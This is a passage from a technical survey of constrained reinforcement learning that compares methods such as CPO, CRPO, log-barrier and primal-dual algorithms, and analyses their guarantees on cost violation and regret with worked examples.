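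The main comparison was with a primal-dual method that used the same trust region and line search. The researchers ran five random seeds on the point-mass tasks and ten on the others. CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in all five tasks, and almost exactly at the limit in the two point-mass tasks. The primal-dual method usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout it. In Ant-Circle, its cost spiked after about 350 updates, when the ant learned to run and the multiplier was too small for the new behaviour. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the point-mass tasks but could greatly reduce the reward.

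Fixed penalties were hard to tune. In Ant-Circle, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost produced an agent that largely ignored the limit, while a penalty of 5 produced one that never learned to earn any reward.

These results support CPO's practical value, but they don't test the bound closely. Except in Point-Gather, the main learning curves show the shaped cost, which is higher than the true cost. In a separate comparison, CPO nearly met the true limit without shaping and came closer with it. The curves also average over seeds, so low costs in some runs can offset violations in others. Later results, such as the tests by Lu and colleagues in the previous section, have been less consistent.

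### Why near-feasible updates need not reach the optimum

Achiam and colleagues did not prove that CPO converges to the best feasible policy. Their bound on each update's violation doesn't imply convergence, because an agent that never changes a feasible starting policy also satisfies it. Their theorem on reward uses the same formula, with reward advantages in place of cost advantages, to limit how much reward a single update can lose, but it doesn't bound the optimality gap after any number of updates.

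CPO does reach the optimum on an easy problem. The two-action problem with a limit of 0.25 has only one decision, so the state distribution cannot shift and the surrogate is exact. With exact calculations and δ = 0.01, a policy that starts by playing risky with probability 0.05 reaches 0.25 in five updates and stays there, instead of circling as NPG-PD does.

The two-room example shows how CPO can get stuck. Suppose pressing the second button now earns a reward of 1, and the agent never presses either button. The surrogate predicts no gain from any change, so CPO can leave the policy unchanged. Kakade and Langford describe a less artificial case, a chain of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. An agent that picks actions at random needs more than 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal, and until then its data contain no information about how to improve.

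They remedy this by letting the agent restart from a wide range of states. They prove that, with such restarts and a reliable way of finding improvements, their method stops after a limited number of updates at a policy close to the optimum. The error bound depends on how much more often the optimal policy visits any state than the restart distribution samples it. This resembles the coverage assumption in the guarantees for the final policy. The result applies only to problems without constraints, and CPO has no such restarts.

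Even the version of CPO that has guarantees can stop too early. With fixed penalty coefficients, the penalty grows in proportion to step size, as does the predicted gain for small steps. If the penalty grows faster than the gain, leaving the policy unchanged is better than taking any small step.

### Long-run averages and fixed-length episodes

CPO's bound is useless for agents that run indefinitely with a limit on the average cost per step. Converting the bound from discounted totals to cost per step removes one factor of 1/(1−γ), but the remaining factor still grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

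*ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024) replaces the remaining factor with a constant, σ*, that depends on how quickly the starting state stops affecting later states. It assumes that every policy eventually visits all states. σ* is the largest value of 1/√(1−e) over all eigenvalues e ≠ 1 of every policy's transition matrix. When e is close to 1, the starting state matters for a long time.

A problem with two states shows that this constant is too small. A slow action switches between the states with probability 0.01 and a fast action with probability 0.99. An agent that always picks the slow action spends half its time in each state. If it picks the fast action 1% of the time in the second state, it spends 66% of its time in the first, a shift of 16 percentage points. The lemma in *ACPO* allows a shift of only 3.5 points, so the violation bound built on it is not reliable. The earlier bound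 that Agnihotri and colleagues set out to tighten allows 25 points in this problem. It uses Kemeny's constant, the expected number of steps to reach a state drawn from the long-run distribution.

ACPO may still work well in practice. Over five runs, it earned 52.5% more average reward than CPO on Point-Gather and 41.1% more on Ant-Gather. It violated the limits more on two tasks with many more dimensions, though Agnihotri and colleagues report that it still beat the other methods there. The comparison with CPO favours ACPO somewhat, because CPO optimised a discounted total with γ = 0.999 while the evaluation used the long-run average.

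Fixed-length episodes need another bound. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) presents e-COP, which is based on a formula for the difference between policies in such episodes. The bound is much smaller when the horizon is short. Point-Gather episodes last 15 steps, and if the action probabilities change by 7 points in every state, the argument behind CPO's bound allows an excess of about 15ε_C without discounting. This is far below 5,600ε_C, but the limit in that task is only 0.1.

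### Limiting peaks and rare episodes

A limit on the expected total cost allows an occasional step or episode with a very high cost. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead limits the largest cost at any step of an episode. The method adds the highest cost so far to the state and counts only the amount by which each new cost exceeds it. If the step costs are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, the counted amounts are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.2, which add up to the maximum of 0.7. Because the maximum is now written as a sum over steps, an analysis like CPO's applies.

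An earlier method, SCPO, limited the expected maximum. The newer ASCPO requires the mean of the maximum plus k times its variance to stay within the limit. The actual maximum then stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is the smallest variance of any policy. A value of k is therefore hard to interpret without knowing ψ. With k = 10, the guaranteed probability is 91% if ψ is 0.1 but only 50% if ψ is 0.01.

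*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) constrains the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds the limit. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds this probability for any distribution with a given mean and variance. For the inequality to guarantee a probability of at most 2%, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. The method, Canary, adds the cost so far to the state to estimate the variance, and otherwise follows CPO closely.

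They compared it with a version of CPO that counts an episode's cost as 1 if it exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, and with CVaR-CPO, which limits the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes. They ran each method with 30 seeds per task. The table gives averages over the second half of training.

| Task | Method | Chance of exceeding the limit | Runs that met the 2% target | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
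| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary was the safest method on every task, but it earned much less reward than CPO. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO met the target as often as Canary and earned more reward.

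The theory does not fully explain these results. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run of Canary settled at policies that violated the Cantelli constraint, with the mean typically only six and five standard deviations below the limit, respectively. Some runs still met the 2% target because Cantelli's inequality is conservative. Tangri and Calliess also extend CPO's worst-case bound to their constraint, but note that the bound loosens as the discount factor for costs approaches 1 and does not account for estimation error. The experiments used a discount factor of exactly 1 for costs, which makes the bound infinite.

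### Critics that deliberately overestimate cost

CPO's bound assumes exact cost advantages, but the agent estimates them with a learned critic. If the critic underestimates the cost of unfamiliar actions, the agent may try them before learning that they are unsafe. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains the critic to overestimate the cost, which in this setting is the probability that an episode ends in a catastrophic failure. Besides fitting the data, the training objective raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy would take and lowers it for actions already in the data. This makes the estimates highest for actions that the policy favours but has rarely tried.

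The agent also uses the critic to screen its actions. It draws up to 100 actions from its policy and takes one whose estimated risk of failure is below a threshold, or the least risky one if none qualifies. The threshold is 1−γ times the gap between the limit and the failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 3% and a failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.02%.

If the critic overestimates the cost advantage by Δ on average, their theorem gives, with high probability,

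C(π′) ≤ b + ζ − Δ/(1−γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1−γ)²,

where ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate. The last term is CPO's permitted excess. In this bound, overestimating the advantage has the same effect as lowering the limit by Δ/(1−γ). To cancel the last term at CPO's settings, the overestimate would have to be about 28 times ε_C, which amounts to lowering the limit by 5,600ε_C. A failure probability cannot be negative, so with a limit of 3% no policy could meet the lowered limit unless ε_C were below about five millionths. The practical advantage over simply lowering the limit is that the critic directs its caution at particular actions.

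Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, robot-arm and walking tasks, with a limit of 3% and four seeds. It reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better reward. CPO also reached a near-zero failure rate, but later in training. Even with a limit of 0, the new method failed quite often at first because the critic was still inaccurate. The agent receives no warning other than failure, so it has to fail a few times to learn what to avoid.

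The paper also includes a convergence theorem, but its error bound contains the average multiplier over training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that this term is controlled because the multiplier keeps decreasing, but a decreasing multiplier can level off above zero, and the error bound then does too. The optimal multiplier is usually positive when the constraint is binding, so the theorem does not show convergence to the best feasible policy.

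Researchers are still working on the problem of underestimated costs. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) presents MICE-CPO, which adds an intrinsic cost, generated by the algorithm, to the environment's cost in the constraint. MICE-CPO keeps CPO's trust region and simplified formulas, and takes a step to lower the constrained cost when the policy violates the constraint.

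## Methods without multipliers: switching and barriers

An algorithm can enforce a cost limit without carrying a multiplier from one update to the next. A switching method raises the reward while the cost is acceptable and lowers the cost when it is not. It needs fewer assumptions than a primal-dual method. A barrier method adds a term to the objective that falls without bound as the cost approaches the limit. This can keep every policy during training within the limit, but it needs more assumptions than a primal-dual method.

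### How CRPO switches

Xu, Liang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, introduced constraint-rectified policy optimization, which repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the current policy's expected reward and costs.
2. If every estimated cost is at most its limit plus a tolerance ω, store the policy and take one step that raises the reward.
3. Otherwise, choose any cost that fails this test and take one step that lowers it, ignoring the reward.

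After T updates, CRPO returns one of the stored policies at random. The updates can use any policy-gradient method, and the starting policy need not be feasible.

In the two-action problem with a limit of 0.25, suppose ω = 0.05, so a policy passes the test if it plays the risky action at most 30% of the time. With natural-gradient steps of size α = ln 2, a reward step doubles that action's odds and a cost step halves them.

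| Update | Probability of risky | Passes the test | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | no | lower the cost |
| 2 | 33% | no | lower the cost |
| 3 | 20% | yes, stored | raise the reward |
| 4 | 33% | no | lower the cost |
| 5 | 20% | yes, stored | raise the reward |

The run then alternates between 33% and 20%, and CRPO returns the 20% policy, which is feasible and has an optimality gap of 0.05. A run that starts at 29% alternates between 29% and 45%, and CRPO returns the 29% policy, which exceeds the limit by 0.04. CRPO still oscillates, but it reacts to a violation immediately, so it doesn't swing from "always risky" to "always safe" as NPG-PD did. Smaller steps reduce the oscillation.

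### The theorem and the counting argument

The main theorem covers tabular softmax policies updated by natural policy gradient. Let N be the number of state-action pairs. If α and ω shrink like 1/√T and the cost estimates are accurate enough, then with high probability both the expected optimality gap and the expected violation of the returned policy are at most of order

√N / ((1−γ)^1.5 √T).

The expectation is over the random draw. Reaching error ε takes about 1/ε² updates, and each update needs roughly 1/ε² samples to estimate the action values. The total is about 1/ε⁴ samples, as with NPG-PD.

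This bound grows with the size of the problem, unlike NPG-PD's. For 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.99 and a uniform starting policy, the bound on the gap falls to 1 after about 35 billion updates with the stated constants, compared with 4.9 billion for NPG-PD. One line of the proof also drops a factor of 1/(1−γ), so the dependence on the horizon may be worse than stated, though the 1/√T rate is unaffected.

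The proof has to rule out the possibility that CRPO spends nearly all its updates lowering costs. It tracks KLₜ, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the optimal policy π* to the current policy πₜ. Apart from small error terms, the two kinds of step satisfy

reward step: α (R(π*) − R(πₜ)) ≤ KLₜ − KLₜ₊₁

cost step: α (C(πₜ) − C(π*)) ≤ KLₜ − KLₜ₊₁.

CRPO takes a cost step only if C(πₜ) is above b + ω, while C(π*) is at most b. Every cost step therefore brings the policy closer to π* by at least αω, even though it ignores the reward. Adding up all the steps gives

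α × (total optimality gap of the stored policies) + αω × (number of cost steps) ≤ KL₁ + error terms.

The theorem sets ω large enough that αωT/2 is at least the right-hand side of the inequality. If the stored policies earn at least as much as π* on average, the reward guarantee already holds. Otherwise, their total reward gap to π* is positive, so at most half of the updates can be cost steps and at least T/2 policies are stored. Dividing the inequality by α times the number of stored policies then bounds their average gap by order 1/√T.

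The violation bound is simpler because every stored policy passed the test and so exceeds the limit by at most ω plus the estimation error. This bound applies to each stored policy, whereas NPG-PD's guarantee is an average in which policies under the limit can offset policies over it. The reward guarantee is still an average, so the policy drawn at random may earn little reward. During training, the agent also has to run policies that fail the test, and the theorem does not bound their costs.

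The argument uses no property of π* except its feasibility. It needs neither the Slater condition nor a bound on the multiplier, so it also covers a flat prohibition, where the limit is 0, up to the tolerance. The section on neural-network policies discusses a similar result that Xu and colleagues prove for wide two-layer neural networks.

### Experiments with CRPO

Xu and colleagues compared CRPO with a primal-dual method on two small control tasks, each with two cost limits. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and incurs costs for entering any of five forbidden strips of track or letting the pole tilt more than 6 degrees. In Acrobot, the agent swings up a two-link pendulum and incurs costs for applying torque while a link swings in a prohibited direction. Both methods used TRPO, a trust-region method for unconstrained problems, and networks with two 128-unit layers. The experiments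 used ten random seeds.

CRPO's average costs fell to the limits faster than the primal-dual method's and then stayed almost exactly there. The primal-dual method also met the limits by the end, but it often enforced them too strictly or too loosely during training, and it earned less reward, even after a search for the best step size for its multiplier. The best step size for Cartpole was ten times the best for Acrobot.

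CRPO was much easier to tune than the primal-dual baseline. On Acrobot, tolerances from 0.5 to 10 gave almost identical learning curves. However, these tolerances are all at most 2% of the maximum cost, since an episode lasts 500 steps and each step can add 1 to a cost. The comparison also leaves out primal-dual methods with a better multiplier update, such as the PID controller described earlier.

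### Log barriers

With one constraint, a log-barrier method maximises

R(π) + h ln(b − C(π)),

where h > 0 is the weight of the barrier. The logarithm tends to minus infinity as the margin b − C(π) shrinks to zero. The gradient of this objective is

∇R − (h / (b − C(π))) ∇C,

so the barrier acts like a multiplier of h divided by the current margin. This weight rises automatically as the policy approaches the limit.

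In the two-action problem, the objective is p + h ln(0.25 − p), which is largest at p = 0.25 − h. With h = 0.05, the agent chooses the risky action 20% of the time, and the weight on cost is 0.05/0.05 = 1, the same as the optimal multiplier. The optimality gap is h.

The barrier alone doesn't keep the policy feasible, because a long step can cross the constraint boundary. From p = 0.1, a natural-gradient step with α = 2 multiplies the odds by about 3.8 and moves p to 0.30, where the logarithm is undefined.

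Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, prevent this by tying the step size to the margin. They use LB-SGD, which follows the ordinary gradient of the barrier objective. At each update the agent runs a batch of episodes and calculates a cautious lower bound on its margin and an upper bound on how fast the cost could change in the direction of the step. It then chooses a step short enough to use at most half of the margin.

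The guarantee requires a known starting policy that is strictly feasible. It also requires that, wherever the policy is close to one or more limits, some change in its parameters lowers every cost that is near its limit at no less than a fixed rate. Under these conditions, with high probability, every policy in the run stays within the limits by at least a constant times h.

LB-SGD also guarantees that the final policy's optimality gap is of order h ln(1/h), plus an approximation error if the policy class is too limited. The proof of this bound assumes a weaker version of the Fisher-matrix condition behind Mondal and Aggarwal's faster rate. Softmax policies still violate this weaker condition as they become deterministic, so Ni and Kamgarpour suggest restricting the parameters to a bounded region.

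Reaching error ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error requires about 64 times as many. The bound grows far faster with the horizon. With M constraints, it contains the factor 1/(1−γ)^(10+12M), which at γ = 0.99 is 10⁴⁴ for a single constraint and grows by a factor of 10²⁴ with each further one. The theorem shows that safe training and convergence are compatible, but it does not give a usable estimate of how much data a long task would need.

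In a gridworld test, LB-SGD stayed feasible throughout. RPG-PD, the regularised primal-dual method from the section on final policies, and a log-barrier method with a fixed step size also stayed feasible throughout, once Ni and Kamgarpour had tuned both methods' step sizes by hand. LB-SGD had the practical advantage of setting its own step sizes, and it needed fewer samples than RPG-PD to find the optimal policy.

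### Infeasible starts and noisy costs

If the starting policy violates the limit, the barrier objective is undefined and LB-SGD cannot begin. The agent could first lower the cost until the policy is feasible, which CRPO does automatically, but it would violate the limit in the meantime.

With CRPO, an error of 0.02 in the estimated cost adds at most 0.02 to the violation of a stored policy. With a barrier method, the effect of such an error depends on the margin. Suppose that h and the true margin are both 0.05, so the correct weight on cost is 1. Overestimating the margin by 0.02 lowers the weight to 0.71, and underestimating it by 0.02 raises the weight to 1.67. If h and the true margin are both 0.01, the same overestimate cuts the weight to a third, and the same underestimate makes the estimated margin negative.

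This sensitivity explains most of the sample complexity. An error in the margin is multiplied by roughly h/margin² in the barrier gradient. Since the margin can be as small as order h, the agent has to estimate its cost to within order h², which takes about 1/h⁴ episodes per update. Without an escape direction, the policy can come exponentially close to the limit, with a margin of order e^(−1/h). For h = 0.05, that margin is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the number of episodes needed becomes impractically large.

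Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extended the barrier method to agents that never observe rewards or costs, only yes-or-no judgments from human evaluators. The agent estimates gradients by slightly perturbing its policy and asking evaluators to compare the results, and the perturbed policies are also feasible with high probability. The method guards against noise by using a cautious lower bound on the margin in the barrier gradient, so uncertainty pushes the policy away from the limit. It needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ episodes, as LB-SGD does, and 1/ε⁸ human judgments.

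An experiment with simulated evaluators compared the barrier method with a primal-dual method on a problem with six states, three actions and three constraints. The primal-dual method violated a limit in 66.6% of its updates with low noise and 68.9% with high noise. The barrier method never violated a limit, even with its perturbed policies, but it finished with a larger optimality gap. The theorem doesn't explain the absence of violations. For the low-noise settings, its formula for the uncertainty in the margin gives a value above 40, while the starting margins were between 0.26 and 0.52. The experiment must therefore have used much narrower uncertainty bounds than the theorem requires.

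### Switching where duality fails

When the agent knows the transition probabilities only to within some range, the duality gap can be positive, so the usual argument for primal-dual methods no longer holds. CRPO's counting argument compares each policy directly with π* and doesn't use duality, so switching is a natural candidate for such problems.

Ma and colleagues adapted CRPO to this setting in Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), which replaces every expected reward and cost with its worst case over the possible environments. RRPO also treats the best reward found so far as an additional target:

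- If some worst-case cost exceeds its limit by more than the tolerance, RRPO takes a step to lower it.
- If the costs are acceptable but the reward has dropped below the target by more than the tolerance, it takes a step to raise the reward.
- If both are acceptable, it stores the policy as its output and sets the target to that policy's reward.

RRPO stores only one policy, which avoids CRPO's random draw. In a test on the simulated HalfCheetah robot, the reward of the returned policy varied much less with RRPO than with a robust version of CRPO. However, RRPO's printed pseudocode takes no step after storing a policy, so it would store the same one forever. A working version presumably takes a reward step there, as CRPO does.

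RRPO's theorem bounds both the optimality gap and the worst-case violation by a term of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to the diameter of the uncertainty set, which is the largest difference between the transition probabilities of any two possible environments. The theorem assumes that the worst-case estimates are accurate and that every policy has some minimum chance of visiting each state, even in its worst-case environment.

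The diameter term arises because CRPO's inequalities compare two policies in the same environment, but in a robust problem the worst environment for πₜ may differ from the worst one for π*. An earlier version of the paper overlooked this difference, and Ma and colleagues corrected the error after a public review discussion exposed it. More updates cannot remove the diameter term. In their example of a positive duality gap, the diameter is 0.5, so the theorem guarantees little for the problem that motivated the method. They also acknowledge that ordinary CRPO, trained on a single nominal environment, should have a bound of the same form.

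The evidence for RRPO therefore comes mainly from experiments. In a gridworld that became slippery only at test time, RRPO had learned a longer, safer path than CRPO, whose short path ran beside hazards. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit, RRPO incurred much less cost than CRPO when gravity was 20% stronger than in the nominal environment. On HalfCheetah, it earned more reward than a robust primal-dual method while staying within an energy limit.

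Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, use a different switching rule and obtain a bound without the diameter term. They write the objective as a cost to be minimised and divide it by a large constant. Each update then lowers the larger of this scaled cost and the worst violation. The method finds a fully feasible policy with a gap of at most ε in about 1/ε² updates if the optimal policy itself has a known slack. This assumption is much stronger than the Slater condition, and it fails whenever the best policy lies exactly at the limit, as in the two-action problem. Without it, the method takes about 1/ε⁴ updates and may violate the limit by up to ε.

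Both versions also assume that a single policy is best from every starting state, which is often false in constrained problems. Ganguly and colleagues report that, in a Cartpole test with function approximation, their method found a feasible policy but a robust version of CRPO did not.

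## Keeping the constraint while the agent is still learning

The barrier methods of the previous section keep every policy feasible, but they take short steps and need on the order of 1/ε⁶ episodes. Agents that estimate a model of their environment as they learn have much better guarantees, though these vary in how much violation they allow. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is one unit over the limit in half of its K episodes and one unit under it in the rest, so its weak violation is 0 but its strong violation is K/2.

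Below, each of the K episodes has H steps, and N is the number of state-action pairs.

### Optimism about both reward and cost

The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. After n tries, the average observed reward and cost are probably within about 1/√n of their true values, which gives a confidence interval for each. Efroni and colleagues use these intervals optimistically. Before every episode, the agent assumes the highest plausible rewards and lowest plausible costs, then computes the best policy that meets the limit under those assumptions. If the assumptions are wrong, running the policy produces the data needed to correct them. Since the agent underestimates costs, it never rules out the optimal policy π* as infeasible.

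The resulting policies can exceed the limit, but only by about the size of the estimation error. In the two-action problem with a limit of 0.25, the lowest plausible cost of the risky action after 100 tries might be 0.9 instead of the true 1. The agent then takes that action with probability 0.25/0.9, or 27.8%, and exceeds the limit by 0.028. Over K episodes, the errors add up like 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√K, which is about 2√K. The argument bounds each episode's excess separately, so it gives a strong bound of order √K.

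Efroni and colleagues prove this for two of their four algorithms, which solve a linear program over visit counts before every episode. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, the first program has on the order of 100 million variables. The second has about 100,000, at the price of larger constant terms in the bounds. The other two algorithms use a multiplier instead and are much cheaper to run, but their √K bounds are only weak. The researchers left open whether such methods could have strong bounds. (The comparison table of Zhu and colleagues lists the whole paper as having only weak bounds, which overlooks the two linear-programming algorithms.)

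### Primal-dual methods without cancellation

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, proved the first sublinear strong bounds for an efficient primal-dual method. An augmented Lagrangian method from 2023 already had a sublinear strong bound, but it required much more computation. The 2024 method damps the oscillation with an entropy bonus and a multiplier penalty, and uses optimistic estimates. Its strong regret (the total reward shortfall, without cancellation between episodes) and strong violation both grow at most like K^0.93.

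The exact exponent is 13/14, so the bound on the average violation per episode shrinks very slowly, like K^(−1/14). Halving the bound takes 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, times as many episodes. After a million episodes, K^(−1/14) is still about 0.37.

Müller and colleagues also ran simulations on a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps. The ordinary primal-dual method kept violating the limit throughout the run. A larger learning rate made it oscillate faster but didn't change the size of the swings. The regularised method settled down with hand-tuned settings, but with the settings from the theorem, the benefit takes many episodes to appear.

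*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reduced both strong bounds to √K, the best possible rate, by using a multiplier that takes only two values instead of changing gradually. The multiplier is 0 if the optimistic cost estimate of the current policy is within the limit, and (H+1)/ξ otherwise, where ξ is the largest slack any policy can achieve. In the two-action problem, the nonzero value is 2/0.25 = 8, eight times the optimal multiplier.

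The large penalty stops safe episodes from cancelling out violations in others. By the duality argument, breaking the limit can gain at most H/ξ of extra reward per unit of violation, and the penalty is higher than that. So no policy, safe or unsafe, can have a higher Lagrangian value than π*, apart from estimation errors. Each episode's shortfall relative to π* is then zero or more, so a bound on the total shortfall also bounds the strong violation. However, the user has to supply ξ, and the theorem does not cover the final policy.

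The method of Zhu and colleagues needs neither ξ nor the Slater condition. Its multiplier sums only positive violations, and the penalty grows exponentially with that total. The strong violation is of order √K even if an adversary picks new costs for every episode, provided the agent sees all the costs afterwards. The reward guarantee is weaker because it bounds only signed regret and, under adversarial costs, compares the agent only with policies that meet the limit in every episode. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) also counts only positive estimated violations, and obtains √K for both regret and strong violation in problems with linear structure.

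### A safety margin that shrinks

In February 2026, Zuo and colleagues presented FlexDOME, a regularised primal-dual method whose total strong violation grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. It tightens the limit by a safety margin that shrinks like t^(−1/6), where t is the episode number. Earlier methods with margins let the sum of the margins offset the sum of the violations, which is enough only for a weak bound. FlexDOME's margin instead has to outlast the error in each episode. The excess in episode t is at most

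[ error in episode t − margin in episode t ]₊

and the errors shrink at least as fast as the margin, up to logarithmic factors. With a large enough constant in the margin, the excess is eventually zero and the total stops growing.

Each episode loses reward in proportion to the margin. The margin in episode t is proportional to t^(−1/6), so summing over K episodes gives a strong regret of order K^(5/6). An earlier algorithm, CV-OPS, achieved near-constant strong violation, but with only a weak bound on regret and no guarantee for the final policy. FlexDOME was the first primal-dual method to combine near-constant strong violation with sublinear strong regret and a guarantee for the final policy.

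The constant can be enormous because the proof allows a violation of up to H, the episode length, in every episode of an initial phase, when the margin may be too large for any policy to satisfy the tightened limit. The bound on the length of this phase grows at least as fast as H⁹, which is about two million for the five-step episodes in the experiments. Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by 10⁻⁵ in those experiments because the theoretical one was too cautious. FlexDOME then kept violations near zero while two other primal-dual methods oscillated, but the theorem does not cover a margin that small.

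The table compares the bounds without their logarithmic factors. It includes a 2024 method by Kitamura and others, which improved on the exponent in Müller and colleagues' bound. The fourth column gives the factor by which the number of episodes must grow to halve the bound on average strong violation.

| Method | Strong violation | Regret | Factor to halve violation | Final policy covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
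| Efroni and colleagues, linear programs | √K | √K, strong | 4 | no |
| Efroni and colleagues, multipliers | weak bound only | √K, weak | – | no |
| Müller and colleagues | K^(13/14) | K^(13/14), strong | 16,384 | yes |
| Kitamura and others, 2024 | K^(6/7) | K^(6/7), strong | 128 | yes |
| Stradi and colleagues | √K | √K, strong | 4 | no |
| Zhu and colleagues | √K | √K, weak | 4 | no |
| Zuo and colleagues, FlexDOME | near-constant | K^(5/6), strong | 2 | yes |

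### Why zero violation requires a known safe policy

All of these methods break the limit at some point. Müller and colleagues point out that an agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot avoid this. Suppose an agent faces the two-action problem without knowing which action is risky. Any policy plays one of the actions at least half the time. If that action is the risky one, the expected cost is at least 0.5, twice the limit. So the agent has no first policy that is sure to meet the limit, and it has to run one to learn which action is risky.

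Methods with zero violation therefore start from a policy known to be safe, with a known slack ξ₀. They still estimate reward optimistically, but they estimate cost pessimistically, accepting a policy only if it meets the limit under the highest plausible costs. Early on, the confidence intervals may be so wide that no policy passes this test, and the agent then falls back on the safe policy.

It can still learn about a doubtful policy by running it occasionally. If w is the highest plausible cost of the candidate policy and w exceeds the limit b, the agent runs the safe policy with probability

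(w − b) / (w − b + ξ₀)

and the candidate otherwise. In the two-action problem, with "always safe" as the known policy and w = 1, this probability is 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25) = 0.75. The expected cost is then at most 0.25, even if the candidate really does cost 1. If the data later show that the candidate costs at most 0.5, the agent can run it half the time.

The agent draws its policy once per episode, as with a mixture policy. "Zero violation in every episode" therefore refers to the expected cost over the draw, and the agent may still follow an unsafe policy for an entire episode.

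A cautious start slows learning. With ξ₀ = 0.01 instead of 0.25, the agent can run the candidate in only about one episode in 76. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) shows that the agent need not stay this slow. Its algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a safer policy while meeting the limit in every episode. Within about 1/(ξ₀ξ) episodes, where ξ is the largest possible slack, it finds a policy with slack of at least ξ/2, which it then uses as the fallback.

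Up to constants, logarithms and the size of the problem, the regret drops from √K/ξ₀ to √K/ξ + 1/(ξ₀ξ). For K = 10,000, ξ₀ = 0.01 and ξ = 0.25, it drops from 10,000 to 800. Zuo and Stradi also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm with zero violation can improve how the regret depends on K, ξ₀ and ξ. In their setting, the rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes, while the costs follow a fixed distribution.

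### How rarely the safe policy is needed

These methods keep counts for every state, which is impossible when there are too many states to list. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extended zero violation to linear CMDPs, in which the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of each state and action. The best earlier method for linear CMDPs broke the limit during learning, and its computation grew as K^H.

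The agent follows a simple rule to decide when to use the safe policy. Before each episode, it calculates how uncertain it is about the cost of the safe policy itself:

1. If the uncertainty is more than ξ₀/2, it runs the safe policy and collects data.
2. Otherwise, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit.

The second step always has a solution because the safe policy passes the test. The pessimistic estimate exceeds the true expected cost by at most twice the uncertainty, and that bound is now at most ξ₀. The safe policy's expected cost is ξ₀ below the limit, so its pessimistic estimate still meets the limit. In each episode, the agent runs a single policy whose expected cost meets the limit with high probability, rather than choosing randomly between a safe and an unsafe policy.

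Kitamura and colleagues bound the number of episodes spent on the safe policy, and they explain the argument for problems with a single decision. The uncertainty about the safe policy shrinks roughly like 1/√n after n uses, so getting it below ξ₀/2, where ξ₀ is the slack, takes on the order of 1/ξ₀² uses. The full bound over K episodes grows like d²(ln K)²/ξ₀². They call it logarithmic, but one of its factors contains a second logarithm. Going from ten thousand to a hundred million episodes therefore only about quadruples the bound, as does halving the slack.

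Pessimism may also exclude π* for a long time. Optimism normally works because the agent's chosen policy looks at least as good as π*, and this comparison fails if π* isn't among the options. A mixture of the safe policy and π* does pass the test, so the proof uses that mixture in the comparison instead. Enlarging the reward bonus by a factor of order 1/ξ₀ makes the mixture look at least as good as π*. The agent never has to compute the mixture, because it appears only in the proof.

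For longer episodes, the method uses a softmax policy with one adjustable number that balances optimism about reward against pessimism about cost. A bisection search finds a suitable value, so the computation does not depend on the number of states. The regret is of order √(d⁵H⁸K)/ξ₀, plus a term of order 1/ξ₀². Ignoring constants, with ten features, ten steps per episode and ξ₀ = 1, the leading term falls below the largest possible regret, HK, only after about 10¹¹ episodes. The theorem covers only one constraint. When Kitamura and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether the factor 1/ξ₀ in front of √K was necessary for fixed rewards.

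### Limits on every step

A limit on the total cost of an episode suits a drone that can briefly use a lot of power as long as its battery lasts the flight. Where a single bad decision can do harm, a designer may instead want to limit the expected cost of each action. In the two-action problem, a limit of 0.25 per step rules out the risky action altogether, so the best reward falls from 0.25 to 0.

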